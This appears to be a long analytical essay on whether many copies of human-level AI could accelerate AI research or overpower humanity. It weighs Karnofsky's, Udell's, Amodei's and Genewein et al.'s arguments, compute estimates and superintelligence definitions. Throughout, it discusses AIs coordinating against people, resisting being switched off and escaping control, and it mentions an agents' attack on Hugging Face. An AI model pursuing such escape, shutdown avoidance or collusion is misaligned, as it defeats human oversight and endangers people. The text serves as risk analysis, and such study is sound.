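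Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) offer a striking reply in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They gave a small model puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so it couldn't have seen them before. It solved none of them in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt succeeded, which left nothing to reward. So they first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, until the model occasionally solved a whole puzzle, and then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

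Failing 128 times doesn't prove that q was zero. With a q of one in a thousand, a model would fail 128 times in a row 88% of the time. But even if q was above zero, training turned an ability that was useless in practice into a dependable one. Sun and colleagues found a more serious limit in a separate set of tasks. Trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems but still struggled when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

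Partial credit helps so much because it breaks one big jump into steps. Suppose a solution needs four ideas, and an attempt has a one in ten chance of finding each of them. Finding all four in the same attempt would take an average of 10,000 attempts. If a checker can confirm each idea separately, the average falls to 40, or ten per idea. Working in stages can therefore make an ability fairly easy to reach even when a single attempt would almost certainly fail.

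Other replies found smaller gains. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions by searching for one fact and using it to decide what to search for next. Out of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the original had failed in all 64 attempts, and failed one that the original had solved. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, it gained three problems and lost three. *KARL* (2026) also reports that a trained search agent solved problems that the original model never solved. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found new abilities on a type of logic puzzle but little sign of them in mathematics, perhaps because models see so much mathematics before this training begins.

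Reinforcement learning can add abilities, at least when the rewards lead up to them in stages, but it often only makes existing abilities more reliable. These experiments used fairly small models and little training by the standards of the leading companies, so they probably understate what reinforcement learning can do.

Yue and colleagues found that a model gains new abilities when it trains on the output of a stronger one. A population of AIs as capable as the best humans would have no stronger model to learn from, so it would have to produce better examples by thinking for longer, as AlphaZero did.

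### A million AI researchers

The population could also work on AI itself, designing new models and better ways to train them. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), uses three imaginary companies to estimate how much this would speed up progress.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
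| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median for a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (chip-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company with AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. These researchers experience 50 years in each calendar year, so in one of their subjective years the company's 10 million chips do only as much work as 200,000 would in a calendar year. AutomatedCorp closely resembles the standard population but has a fifth as many members.

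SlowCorp, a hypothetical company meant to test our intuitions, has the same total computing as NormalCorp but fewer and less talented staff, who have only a week to work. Greenblatt, who did most of the writing, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's week of progress in at most a tenth of a year. If losing that much labor slows progress tenfold, then gaining at least as much should speed it up about tenfold. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp, making a year's worth of algorithmic progress in 18 days.

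The step down to SlowCorp might not mirror the step up to AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers by cutting SlowCorp's staff only fivefold, while AutomatedCorp's grows fiftyfold. They also concede that a week may be awkwardly short for getting anything done, and that a few brilliant researchers may matter more than many ordinary ones. But they ask us to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do. If these aliens denied that faster researchers would help, they would be wrong, because we are those faster researchers. Anyone who denies that AutomatedCorp's extra speed would help has to explain why speed stops being useful at exactly the human level.

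The thought experiment is good for exposing inconsistent views, but we can't use it to determine whether the right number is 20 or three, because the tenfold slowdown it starts from is a guess.

Computing power is the best reason to expect a lower number, because thinking faster doesn't provide any more chips for experiments. NormalCorp has 2,500 chips for each researcher. AutomatedCorp has the equivalent of one, measured in the researchers' own time. Running the researchers takes chips as well. Greenblatt and Lifland assume about ten H100s for each, or a fifth of the company's total. At that rate the standard population would need all 10 million chips just to think, and would have none left for experiments. (By Dean's forecast, a population that size would leave most of a company's capacity free.)

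Greenblatt and Lifland compare the problem to growing wheat, where losing most of your water ruins the harvest but having a hundred times as much barely improves it. They doubt that AI research works this way, because researchers kept finding good uses for computing power as their supply grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* answered that the largest models had grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers could run no more experiments at close to full size than before. If those are the experiments that matter, the history doesn't show that we can do without them. The commenter doubted that anybody could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, which may have been too weak to show whether the idea worked.

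Another participant suggested that the AIs could make their biggest training run a thousand times smaller and run lots of experiments near that size. This would set them back a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter thought this was plausible. If progress at that size were 20 times as fast, the AIs would make up the lost four years in about ten weeks. So a shortage of chips would slow the population down a good deal, but it probably wouldn't stop it.

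Genewein and colleagues similarly find it plausible that AIs no better than people at AI research would still speed it up, until something else limited progress. Research gets harder as a field matures, and chip design came to need 18 times as many researchers. This doesn't worry them much, because a company could increase its number of AI researchers by the same factor within hours if it diverted chips from other work. They also see several ways around a shortage of training data. They put more weight on the need to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results, and on the time it takes to manufacture better chips. Governments might also slow AI development deliberately.

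Two of the frictions Genewein and colleagues discuss have more to do with quality. One is that current models may only be able to recombine concepts people have already formed. They think it highly improbable that a model trained only on texts from before Newton could have worked out general relativity. Real AI might have this weakness, but the standard population doesn't, because by definition it is as good as the best humans at forming new concepts.

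The other is that nobody knows how to measure general intelligence above the human level, and developers need such a measure to tell whether a new version of a mind is better. Genewein and colleagues call this one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improving AI. A population could easily tell whether its new model was better at chess or at proving theorems, but it would have much more trouble telling whether the model had better political judgment, and might end up with one that was only good at passing tests. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) likewise argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence.

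### How long the cap lasts

The consequences depend on why the population's members are no smarter than the best humans. It may be that no mind of any kind can think better than the best people do. In that case the second step of the argument from indirect reach is false. Training and research could make the instances faster, cheaper and more reliable, but not smarter. They could still make 30,000 attempts at a problem and build specialized tools that outperform them, as people did with Go programs. They would solve many problems that no person ever would, mostly in fields where they could check the results, but in politics or war they would be more like an enormous staff of excellent advisers.

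It is also possible that better minds can exist but nobody at our level could work out how to build one. This is harder to believe now that people have built AI that outdoes them in mathematics. Every route to a better mind, including those made up of smaller improvements, would also have to contain at least one step that was too hard.

If the members only start out level with the best humans, the cap describes only the population's starting point. Greenblatt and Lifland think that if AI researchers made algorithms improve more than 20 times as fast, a year of their work would probably bring at least three years' worth of overall AI progress. Even if this estimate is much too high, the cap would still be temporary. The population might choose to keep the cap, since a smarter AI might not share its aims, but the cap would last only as long as every group able to build a smarter AI made the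 same choice.

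## The argument that human-level AI could overpower humanity

AIs no smarter than people might still be dangerous, because there could be so many of them. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case for this in 2022. He had found that many people thought the idea of AI going to war with humanity was comical. He believed a vastly superhuman mind could win such a war, but argued that enough copies of an AI with ordinary human ability could win it too.

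By defeating humanity, Karnofsky meant killing people, enslaving them or containing them by force. He left aside whether AIs would ever aim at this and asked only what would happen if they did. His argument comes down to three premises:

1. Whoever trains the first human-level AI can run a vast number of copies of it.
2. The copies act together.
3. A population comparable to humanity in size and skill could defeat it.

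If all three hold, AI can overpower humanity without being smarter than the best humans, which is what the capped version of the risk argument has to show. Karnofsky's AI is slightly less capable than top-human-level AI. It can do whatever a person working remotely can do, with skills like those of an unusually well-paid scientist or engineer.

### Three hundred million years of work

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which used "biological anchors", such as the computing power of the brain, to forecast when AI would transform the world. He supposed that such AI would arrive in about 2036, that training it would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. Then

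10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

So the computation used to train the model would be enough to run 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times Google's staff, and about 6% of the world's five billion working-age people. The number that could run at once depends on how long training took, because faster training needs more chips. The chips could run 300 million copies at once if training took a year, or more than 900 million if it took four months.

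Karnofsky made these assumptions in 2022 for a simplified example, and better numbers are now available. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 1/2,000 of the 10^30 Karnofsky assumed. But training runs for leading models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach 10^30 around 2030, well ahead of his schedule.

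Present models are also cheaper to run than he assumed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations for each token. Producing tokens at the pace of human thought, about eight a second, then takes between 0.8 and 5 trillion operations per second, at most a twentieth of Karnofsky's figure. If Grok 4 cost as much to run as GPT-5, the computing that trained it would pay for

5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.8 to 5 × 10^12) = 1 to 6 × 10^14 seconds, or 3 to 20 million years.

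GPT-5 uses 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person on an hour's software work, which reduces the total to between 100,000 and 6 million years. Even this range is probably too high, because chips tend to use less of their capacity when running a model than when training one.

Estimates of how many copies companies can run vary just as widely. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, estimates that around 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. If they produced the 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimates, each was writing 1,100 tokens a second, about as fast as the quickest model on the market in 2026. More likely, each instance was handling a dozen or more conversations at once, or one of the estimates is wrong.

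Epoch AI's own estimate of 7 million digital workers is no more certain. Some researchers instead divide a company's computing power by the amount a human brain might need, often estimated at 10^15 operations per second. That method gives only about 100,000 workers for the same OpenAI chips.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents could run on all the AI hardware made from 2025 through 2027, based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits production. With the most capable models of 2026, the hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If they never stopped, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. These totals assume that every chip runs agents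 and none trains new models. Builders may also take a while to get the chips into working data centers.

These figures are also totals for the whole world, whereas Karnofsky's premise is about whoever trains the model. A company with a tenth of this hardware could run 3 to 17 million of the best agents, which is still a lot but far fewer than 300 million.

Any shortage of AI agents may not last long. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. At that pace, 10 million agents would become 300 million in a little over two years, though Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

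One of Karnofsky's readers objected that a developer that rents its chips and spends 99% of its budget on training couldn't afford to run 300 million copies of its AI. Karnofsky answered that training such a system is a speculative bet, and that once the bet had succeeded, at least as much money again would probably be available to run copies. This seems right, because a company whose AI could do any remote job would have little trouble raising money, though it would have to bid for chips against rivals that also wanted to run many copies.

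### What if each copy is expensive?

The first human-level AI might need to reason at enormous length to reach that level, in which case its developer could run only a few copies. Genewein and colleagues take this possibility seriously, noting that more advanced AIs may need much more computing and that a large share of useful work may require the largest models. This is especially likely in contests such as cyber-defense, where each side spends more because the other does.

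The usual reply, which their figures also support, is that the cost wouldn't stay high. If computing costs keep falling fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The prices customers pay for a given level of performance have fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on one estimate and 13 on another, partly because companies compete on price.

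The table shows what this would do to Karnofsky's 300 million copies if each turned out to cost more than he assumed.

| Cost of a copy, compared with Karnofsky's assumption | Copies at first | Years to reach 300 million if costs fall 4× a year | Years if costs fall 13× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 30 million | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 100 times | 3 million | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 300,000 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
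| 10,000 times | 30,000 | 6.6 | 3.6 |

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same reply, using examples from the history of computing. There were not many years when only the most powerful computers could recognize speech or draw three-dimensional graphics in real time.

High costs would delay a huge population of human-level AIs, probably by a few years, rather than prevent it. The delay could matter a great deal, since people could study human-level AI while it was scarce. A shortage of chips might lengthen the delay. Epoch AI thinks a shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, and that it would raise the price of the best models while everyday users switched to smaller ones. A developer that owned its chips wouldn't pay that price directly, but it would lose the rental income from every chip it used to run its own copies.

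People might also choose to run only a few copies of the AI. Karnofsky doesn't find this very reassuring, because the unused computing power would still exist. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, compares such a world to dry tinder waiting for sparks. Anyone who got hold of the model and enough chips, including the AI itself, could run the large number of copies that everyone else had chosen not to.

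### Would the copies act together?

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose, without arguing for it, that "for some weird reason" people kept building AIs that coordinated against them. That is fair in a thought experiment, but applying the argument to the real world requires a reason to expect that people would build such AIs.

Many owners control the world's AI computing. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of it in 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers and to systems largely unrelated to language models, such as video recommenders. Ownership may become more concentrated, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the overall industry.

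Karnofsky answers that only the totals matter, because if AIs everywhere are willing to cooperate against people, it makes no difference which company owns which AI. That is true, but it assumes the AIs would cooperate, which divided ownership was supposed to give us reason to doubt. Rival companies give their models different instructions, and perhaps different aims. A balance of power between them would break down only if the models cared more about defeating humanity than about whatever divided them.

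Several of Karnofsky's readers made this point about goals. One suggested that even a small difference between the goals of two powerful AIs might end their cooperation. Another asked why AIs built in different places for different purposes wouldn't have goals as varied as people's. Karnofsky replied that he saw no clear answer, but that AIs developed by very similar methods might well have more in common with one another than with humans.

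The economist Robin Hanson gives the fullest picture of fast digital minds that don't unite. In *The Age of Em* (2016) he imagines a world with billions of brain emulations, or "ems", most of them copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. There are easily enough ems to meet Karnofsky's requirement for numbers, but they compete with each other for work until their wages barely cover the cost of the hardware they run on. They also depend on contracts, courts and property rights. Because the same rules protect humans' savings, Hanson thinks the ems would have good reason to leave those savings alone.

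Hanson's scenario is a useful reminder that a million copies need not form an army. But ems are copies of people and inherit human habits, which an AI trained from scratch may lack. Humanity also doesn't do especially well in Hanson's world. Ems do nearly all the work and make most of the decisions, so humanity loses control of its future even without a war. People live off their investments, and anyone without investments is in serious trouble.

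The best reply to all these doubts is that copies of one model share an origin. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, by David Udell, suggests that copies with identical values might be extraordinarily good at coordinating. They would already agree on what to achieve and would only need to bargain over how to achieve it.

However, identical values don't always produce identical goals. Each of a thousand copies of a miser wants money for himself. Copies will cooperate if they care about some outcome in the world, but not necessarily if each cares about its own survival or assignment. The experiments with teams of agents fit this distinction fairly well, since instances with conflicting assignments sabotaged each other, while hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together when they all wanted a passing score.

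Copies of a single model could therefore quite plausibly act together, but it is much less plausible that all the world's AIs would. Even if AIs fought each other, that wouldn't necessarily help us. One of Karnofsky's readers compared people in such a war to animals in a human war, where some animals might benefit but none would end up in charge.

### Could they win?

To show why numbers and skill would be enough, Karnofsky asks us to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. He says we should worry about them, and therefore about a similar population of AIs.

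The comparison is a good answer to the objection that AIs have no bodies. Few presidents are physically stronger than their bodyguards, and powerful people achieve most of what they do by talking, writing and paying. AIs could also act through other people, and through computer-controlled machines, so lacking bodies doesn't make them harmless. They would lose much of their speed advantage, though, whenever they had to wait for those people or machines.

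The comparison does much less to answer the objection that people control the hardware, because the humans in it have their own planet, while AIs run in buildings that people own, on electricity that people supply. Karnofsky concedes that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he thinks a large population of them would probably find a way to avoid being switched off. He adds that a fairly modest amount of property could then house an enormous number of AIs.

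At 2025 levels of efficiency, this was wrong. OpenAI used about 480,000 H100-equivalent chips to run models, and Epoch AI estimated that these could do the work of 7 million people. At that rate, a million digital workers would need nearly 70,000 chips. The New Carlisle data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. With the same power per chip, the million workers would draw about 110 megawatts, as much as some 90,000 American homes. The standard population thinks 50 times as fast and works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it would need 150 times as much, or about 10 million chips and 16 gigawatts, which is too much to go unnoticed.

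But Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone make models about three times as efficient to run each year. After five years at that rate, the standard population would fit on about 42,000 chips. The hardware objection is strong today, but it will weaken unless better models need enough extra computing power to cancel out these gains.

By then, switching AI off might also be costly. Karnofsky expects businesses to use AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, so a government that shut them all down would shut down much of its own economy. This argument supports his case better than the idea that AIs would find somewhere safe, for which he offers scenarios instead of evidence. He calls those scenarios speculative and says his case doesn't depend on any one of them.

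People would also have AI to defend them. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on its index of AI capabilities and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a 164. If copies of either model turned on humanity, they would face AI opponents of about equal ability. The best freely downloadable model was only six or seven months behind the leaders in cybersecurity skills. Hostile AI copies running on a tenth of the world's AI chips might be outnumbered nine to one.

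Karnofsky answers that the defenders' AIs might coordinate with the attackers. This is his weakest reply, because it depends on the doubtful version of the premise about acting together, in which AIs from rival companies join forces. Companies that train their models in similar ways may well produce models with similar faults. But two models can both have aims that people would hate without having the same aims, so similar faults wouldn't automatically lead them to cooperate. His reply would be stronger if defense were much harder than attack. If a defender has to protect everything and an attacker needs only one weak point, even a nine-to-one advantage might not be enough.

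Copies of an AI system share its weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program far stronger than any human by exploiting a blind spot that researchers had found. A million copies of that program would all have had the same blind spot, and consulting each other would not have helped.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he doubts that people would respond in time, because in civil wars and revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to succeed together. One reader objected that civil wars divide people, whereas nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so would have a reason to unite, but admitted that humanity's record of uniting against global problems is imperfect. Karnofsky also predicted scattered incidents that wouldn't make the world give up AI, and so far he has been right. Companies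 are still running agents in large numbers after the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

Karnofsky's 300 million AIs would equal only 6% of the world's working-age population, and no country with that share of the world's workers could expect to defeat all the others. But he calls the 300 million only a starting point. The AIs could earn money to pay for more chips, and could look for ways to run more copies on each chip, until they numbered in the billions.

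Critics doubt that so many AIs would accomplish as much as their number suggests. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is skeptical that large numbers of agents working in parallel will dramatically increase capability. The economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may be limited by how well their work can be divided and recombined. These are good reasons to expect a billion AI scientists to produce less than a billion times as much as one. The objections matter less for earning money, since a billion AI programmers or bookkeepers can work for different customers without coordinating.

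### A country of geniuses

The most familiar image of such a population is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase Amodei introduced in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about AI's benefits. The country consists of AI instances that work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. They have no bodies but can use existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei warned that the physical world or slow software might limit their speed.

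In *The Adolescence of Technology* he reused the image to describe a threat. He asked readers to imagine advising a major state on national security when a country of 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in about 2027. Their motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he thought powerful AI could arrive within one or two years.

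The 2026 essay repeats the range of 10 to 100 times human speed, but in describing the country of geniuses, Amodei says that AI can work hundreds of times faster than people. At 10 times human speed, 50 million geniuses would do 500 million years of thinking in a calendar year, a small fraction of what humanity does. At 300 times, they would do 15 billion years of thinking, nearly twice as much as everyone alive could do without sleeping.

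The speed of Amodei's 50 million geniuses matters more than their number. South Korea has slightly more people than that, many of them highly skilled, and nobody expects it to take over the world. To be a threat, a country of this size needs to be faster or more capable than its neighbors, or much more united. Amodei's geniuses are above human level as well as fast, so his opinion that they would have a good chance of taking over the world only partly supports the argument about human-level AI. Karnofsky's AIs are individually less skilled than Amodei's, so his argument needs many more of them.

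### Winning without outnumbering humanity

Udell's argument doesn't depend on there being hundreds of millions of copies of an AI. He imagines a world in which making models bigger no longer adds much intelligence and AIs can't yet redesign themselves to be smarter. Some people hope that AI in such a world would be fairly safe, and that researchers could use it to learn how to make later systems behave. Udell asks whether AI that stayed around human level for years would be that safe.

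He compares it to a colony of human brain emulations that share the same values and run many fast copies of themselves. He thinks they could probably develop a technology powerful enough to end the world by doing a great deal of research very quickly, without first making themselves smarter. Running many fast copies might also take much less computing than training a smarter successor, so an AI that had escaped human control could do it sooner. He therefore concludes that a single escape could be irreversible even if AI never got past roughly human level.

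The conclusion depends heavily on how much research can happen inside a computer. Udell's colony works in fast virtual laboratories, which are useful only insofar as they simulate real ones accurately. When experiments have to happen in the physical world, thinking 50 times as fast may shorten a project by only a factor of two or eight. An escaped AI would also have to find the computing power to run its many copies, which would have been difficult at 2025 efficiency. Still, Udell is right that the AI population doesn't need to be as large as humanity. If a decisive invention required ten years of hard thought, the standard population could reach it in about ten weeks, and a few hundred million more members would hardly help.

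Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further in his reply to Udell. He argues that an AI with the abilities of an ambitious, charismatic and methodical person, but with motives quite unlike a human's, could plausibly kill everyone even if it never copied or improved itself. We can't check this against history, because almost nobody has patiently tried to wipe out all of humanity. Another reader pointed out that many people have tried to wipe out part of humanity, and very few have succeeded. A third thought the few successes should worry us more than the failures reassure us. Another suggested that a hostile AI might only need to do enough damage to stop people from interfering with it, without killing everyone.

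The failures seem to deserve more weight than they get in this exchange. They suggest that one person's abilities, even with terrible intentions, are usually not enough, and that those who did succeed had a state or an army behind them. An AI with human abilities and no copies would need to acquire something similar. Speed and numbers distinguish an AI's position from an ordinary fanatic's.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that an AI has to become a civilization before it can be dangerous. That may be true of humans, they say, but a single AI instance needn't be equivalent to one person and could be far more capable than anyone. This part of their answer doesn't support the capped version of the argument, which assumes that no instance is smarter than the best humans.

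They add that even if taking over required a civilization, an AI could have one almost immediately, because a company can copy a trained model onto as many computers as it has. So if a million instances would be enough, a million could be running soon after the first AI good enough to be one of them. If Anyone Builds It describes an AI population growing as much in minutes as a human population does in hundreds of years. This is realistic as long as there are spare chips. Once those are in use, the population can grow only as fast as factories make new chips and engineers find ways to use them better, which has lately meant growing a few-fold each year.

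A civilization also needs mines, power stations and factories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to rely on ours until it has used them to build more advanced machines and no longer needs people. They point out that humans built all this from nothing without being especially smart. But it took us a very long time, and nobody was trying to stop us. An AI that starts with our factories would be far ahead of our ancestors, provided that it can keep people from taking the factories back. Yudkowsky and Soares think this wouldn't be especially hard for a superintelligence. A population of AIs no smarter than the best humans would have to do it against opponents who were just as clever, knew the factories better and could switch the AIs off.

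## Whether such a population counts as superintelligent

Karnofsky argued that AI could defeat humanity "without superintelligence", a word he reserved for abilities vastly beyond a human's. But a large enough population of fast, human-level AIs would itself be a superintelligence by some well-known definitions.

The table applies these definitions to the standard population. The only new one is the "Levels of AGI" scale, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. The scale grades AI systems by how many people they outperform. A general system reaches level four of five if it does at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults, and level five, superintelligence, if it outperforms everyone.

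| Definition | What superintelligence requires | Does the standard population qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity | One instance doesn't; the whole population might |
| Bostrom (speed) | A mind faster than ours by several powers of ten | Borderline, at 50 times |
| Bostrom (collective) | A group that vastly outperforms every existing mind or organization in many fields | Probably, where the work divides well |
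| Bostrom (quality) | A mind that thinks vastly better than people | No |
| Karnofsky | AI with abilities vastly beyond a human's | No |
| Yudkowsky | AI that thinks better than people, not just faster | No |
| Levels of AGI | A system that outperforms every individual person | One instance only ties with the best; the whole population does |
| Genewein and colleagues | A system that outperforms tens of thousands of experts in about a tenth of the time | Yes, if the work is nearly all thinking and the instances cooperate well |

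Every row is about the same million instances. The answers differ mostly because of whether you judge one instance or the whole system, whether you compare it with the best human or with humanity, and whether it matters how long the work takes.

### The DeepMind test

Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Every member of the standard population is far more capable than that. Their artificial superintelligence (ASI) must be superhuman at virtually everything people do, which excludes specialized systems such as AlphaGo. They allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. To avoid having to separate individuals from collectives, they require an ASI to outperform tens of thousands of experts, who could be recruited from all of humanity. The experts have ten years and the technology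 of 2010, and the ASI has about a tenth of that time.

Suppose there are 50,000 experts. The standard population has 20 times as many members. If the problem takes only thought, and the instances coordinate as well as the experts do, they get through the experts' ten years in

10 years ÷ 50 = 0.2 years = 73 days.

This assumes that the experts think around the clock, which overstates how much they work. At 2,000 working hours a year, ten years of work is 20,000 hours, which an instance completes in 17 days.

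The population has a year to meet the deadline, and each instance does 50 years of thinking in that time. It could waste four-fifths of its effort on bad coordination and still match the experts. It also knows what people have discovered since 2010. The experts would have to treat a genetic disease without CRISPR gene editing, which dates from 2012.

Waiting is a bigger obstacle. Let w be the share of the ten years that the experts spend on waiting that nobody can avoid. The population then needs

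10w + 10(1 − w)/50 years,

which comes to one year when w is about 8%, or ten months of waiting. If w is 5%, the population finishes in a little over eight months. At 20% it needs two years and two months, and at 50% just over five years.

Even a population that thought infinitely fast would miss the deadline if more than one of the ten years were unavoidable waiting. This is a problem with the definition as much as with the population. A trial of whether a drug keeps people alive for five years takes five years, whoever runs it. If the time limit applied strictly to every task, probably nothing could be an ASI. Genewein and colleagues offer the factor of ten only as a rough figure, so they presumably don't mean it that strictly. On a sensible reading, the standard population would pass their test in mathematics and most software. In much of medicine, it might do better work than the experts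 but not ten times faster.

Elsewhere in their report, they describe a system that only matches experts as arguably a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. A single instance of top-human-level AI running at ordinary human speed would meet this more lenient standard.

They also consider millions or billions of AGI instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than at first. They find it "hard to argue" that this wouldn't be the step from AGI to ASI, even if each instance were still at human level. The standard population is at the small end of this range, with one million members and a speed-up of less than two orders of magnitude, but its members are much more capable than the median-level instances they consider. Later they are less confident, calling it an open question which kinds of problems large groups of AIs can solve better than their individual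 members can.

They mention one other definition but don't adopt it: an AI is an ASI if it does virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. They consider this definition more demanding, but the standard population might meet it more easily. Fifty thousand experts would add at most 50,000 years of thinking to the population's 50 million each year, an increase of 0.1%, and none of them would be better at anything than the instances already are. The experts could still help by thinking differently from a million copies of one model.

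### A measure of intelligence without a clock

Behind these definitions is a mathematical measure that two of the report's authors proposed nearly twenty years earlier. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

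Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning any task that sends the agent observations and rewards and responds to its actions. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate.

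K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so a task that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a millionth as much. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it excels at one fairly complicated task and is useless at nearly everything else. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and always picks the action with the best expected result, has the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

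Genewein and colleagues don't try to calculate scores either. They use the measure to argue that intelligence is a continuum, so they don't have to say exactly where AGI ends and ASI begins.

Giving simple environments more weight is the most disputable part of the formula. Legg and Hutter defend it with Occam's razor, which favors the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to define intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter concede that two agents can swap places in the ranking if program length is measured in a different programming language. They also suspect that people might not score very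 well because so much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, which would make it hard to use the measure to explain what "human-level" means.

For the standard population, the most important feature of the formula is that it ignores how long the agent takes to answer. The agent and the environment take turns, with no time limit on the agent's turn, so an agent that answers in a second scores the same as one that gives the same answers after a century. Fast learning raises the score only if it means learning from fewer turns. Legg and Hutter left out resources on purpose. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

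By this measure, thinking 50 times as fast does not in itself raise a system's score. Having a million instances helps less than one might expect, because a single instance with enough memory could do the work of the other 999,999 in turn before it answered. But if each move must be made within one minute, a fast instance gets the equivalent of 50 minutes to think, so it makes better moves and earns a higher score. Genewein and colleagues set a similar limit by requiring an ASI to finish in about a tenth of the time, but the measure itself has no such requirement.

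### One instance or the whole system

Legg and Hutter count anything that receives information and produces actions as an agent, whatever is inside it. A million instances could therefore be one agent if together they produced a single stream of actions.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a similar idea about human groups in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Their argument starts from a voting puzzle in which three engineers have to decide whether a bridge is safe, which requires both the design and the steel to be good.

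| | Is the design good? | Is the steel good? | Is the bridge safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer B | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer is consistent, but separate majorities believe that the design is good, that the steel is good and that the bridge is unsafe. To avoid contradicting itself, a group sometimes has to adopt a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that a group's beliefs aren't simply the sum of its members' beliefs, and that a group which keeps its beliefs and goals coherent can be an agent in its own right. Genewein and colleagues apply this to AI and suggest that a fully automated company might have beliefs and aims distinct from those of the AIs within it.

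By that standard, a million instances that each answer a different customer's email are no more a single agent than a million taxi drivers are. They would become one if they had common goals and a way to settle what they jointly believed. This is probably easier for AIs than for people. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee. In the standard population, a ten-minute conversation with each of a million instances would take 19 years of the executive's own time, or 139 days on the calendar. A thousand copies of the executive would need less than three and a half hours, though the copies would then have to agree on what they had heard.

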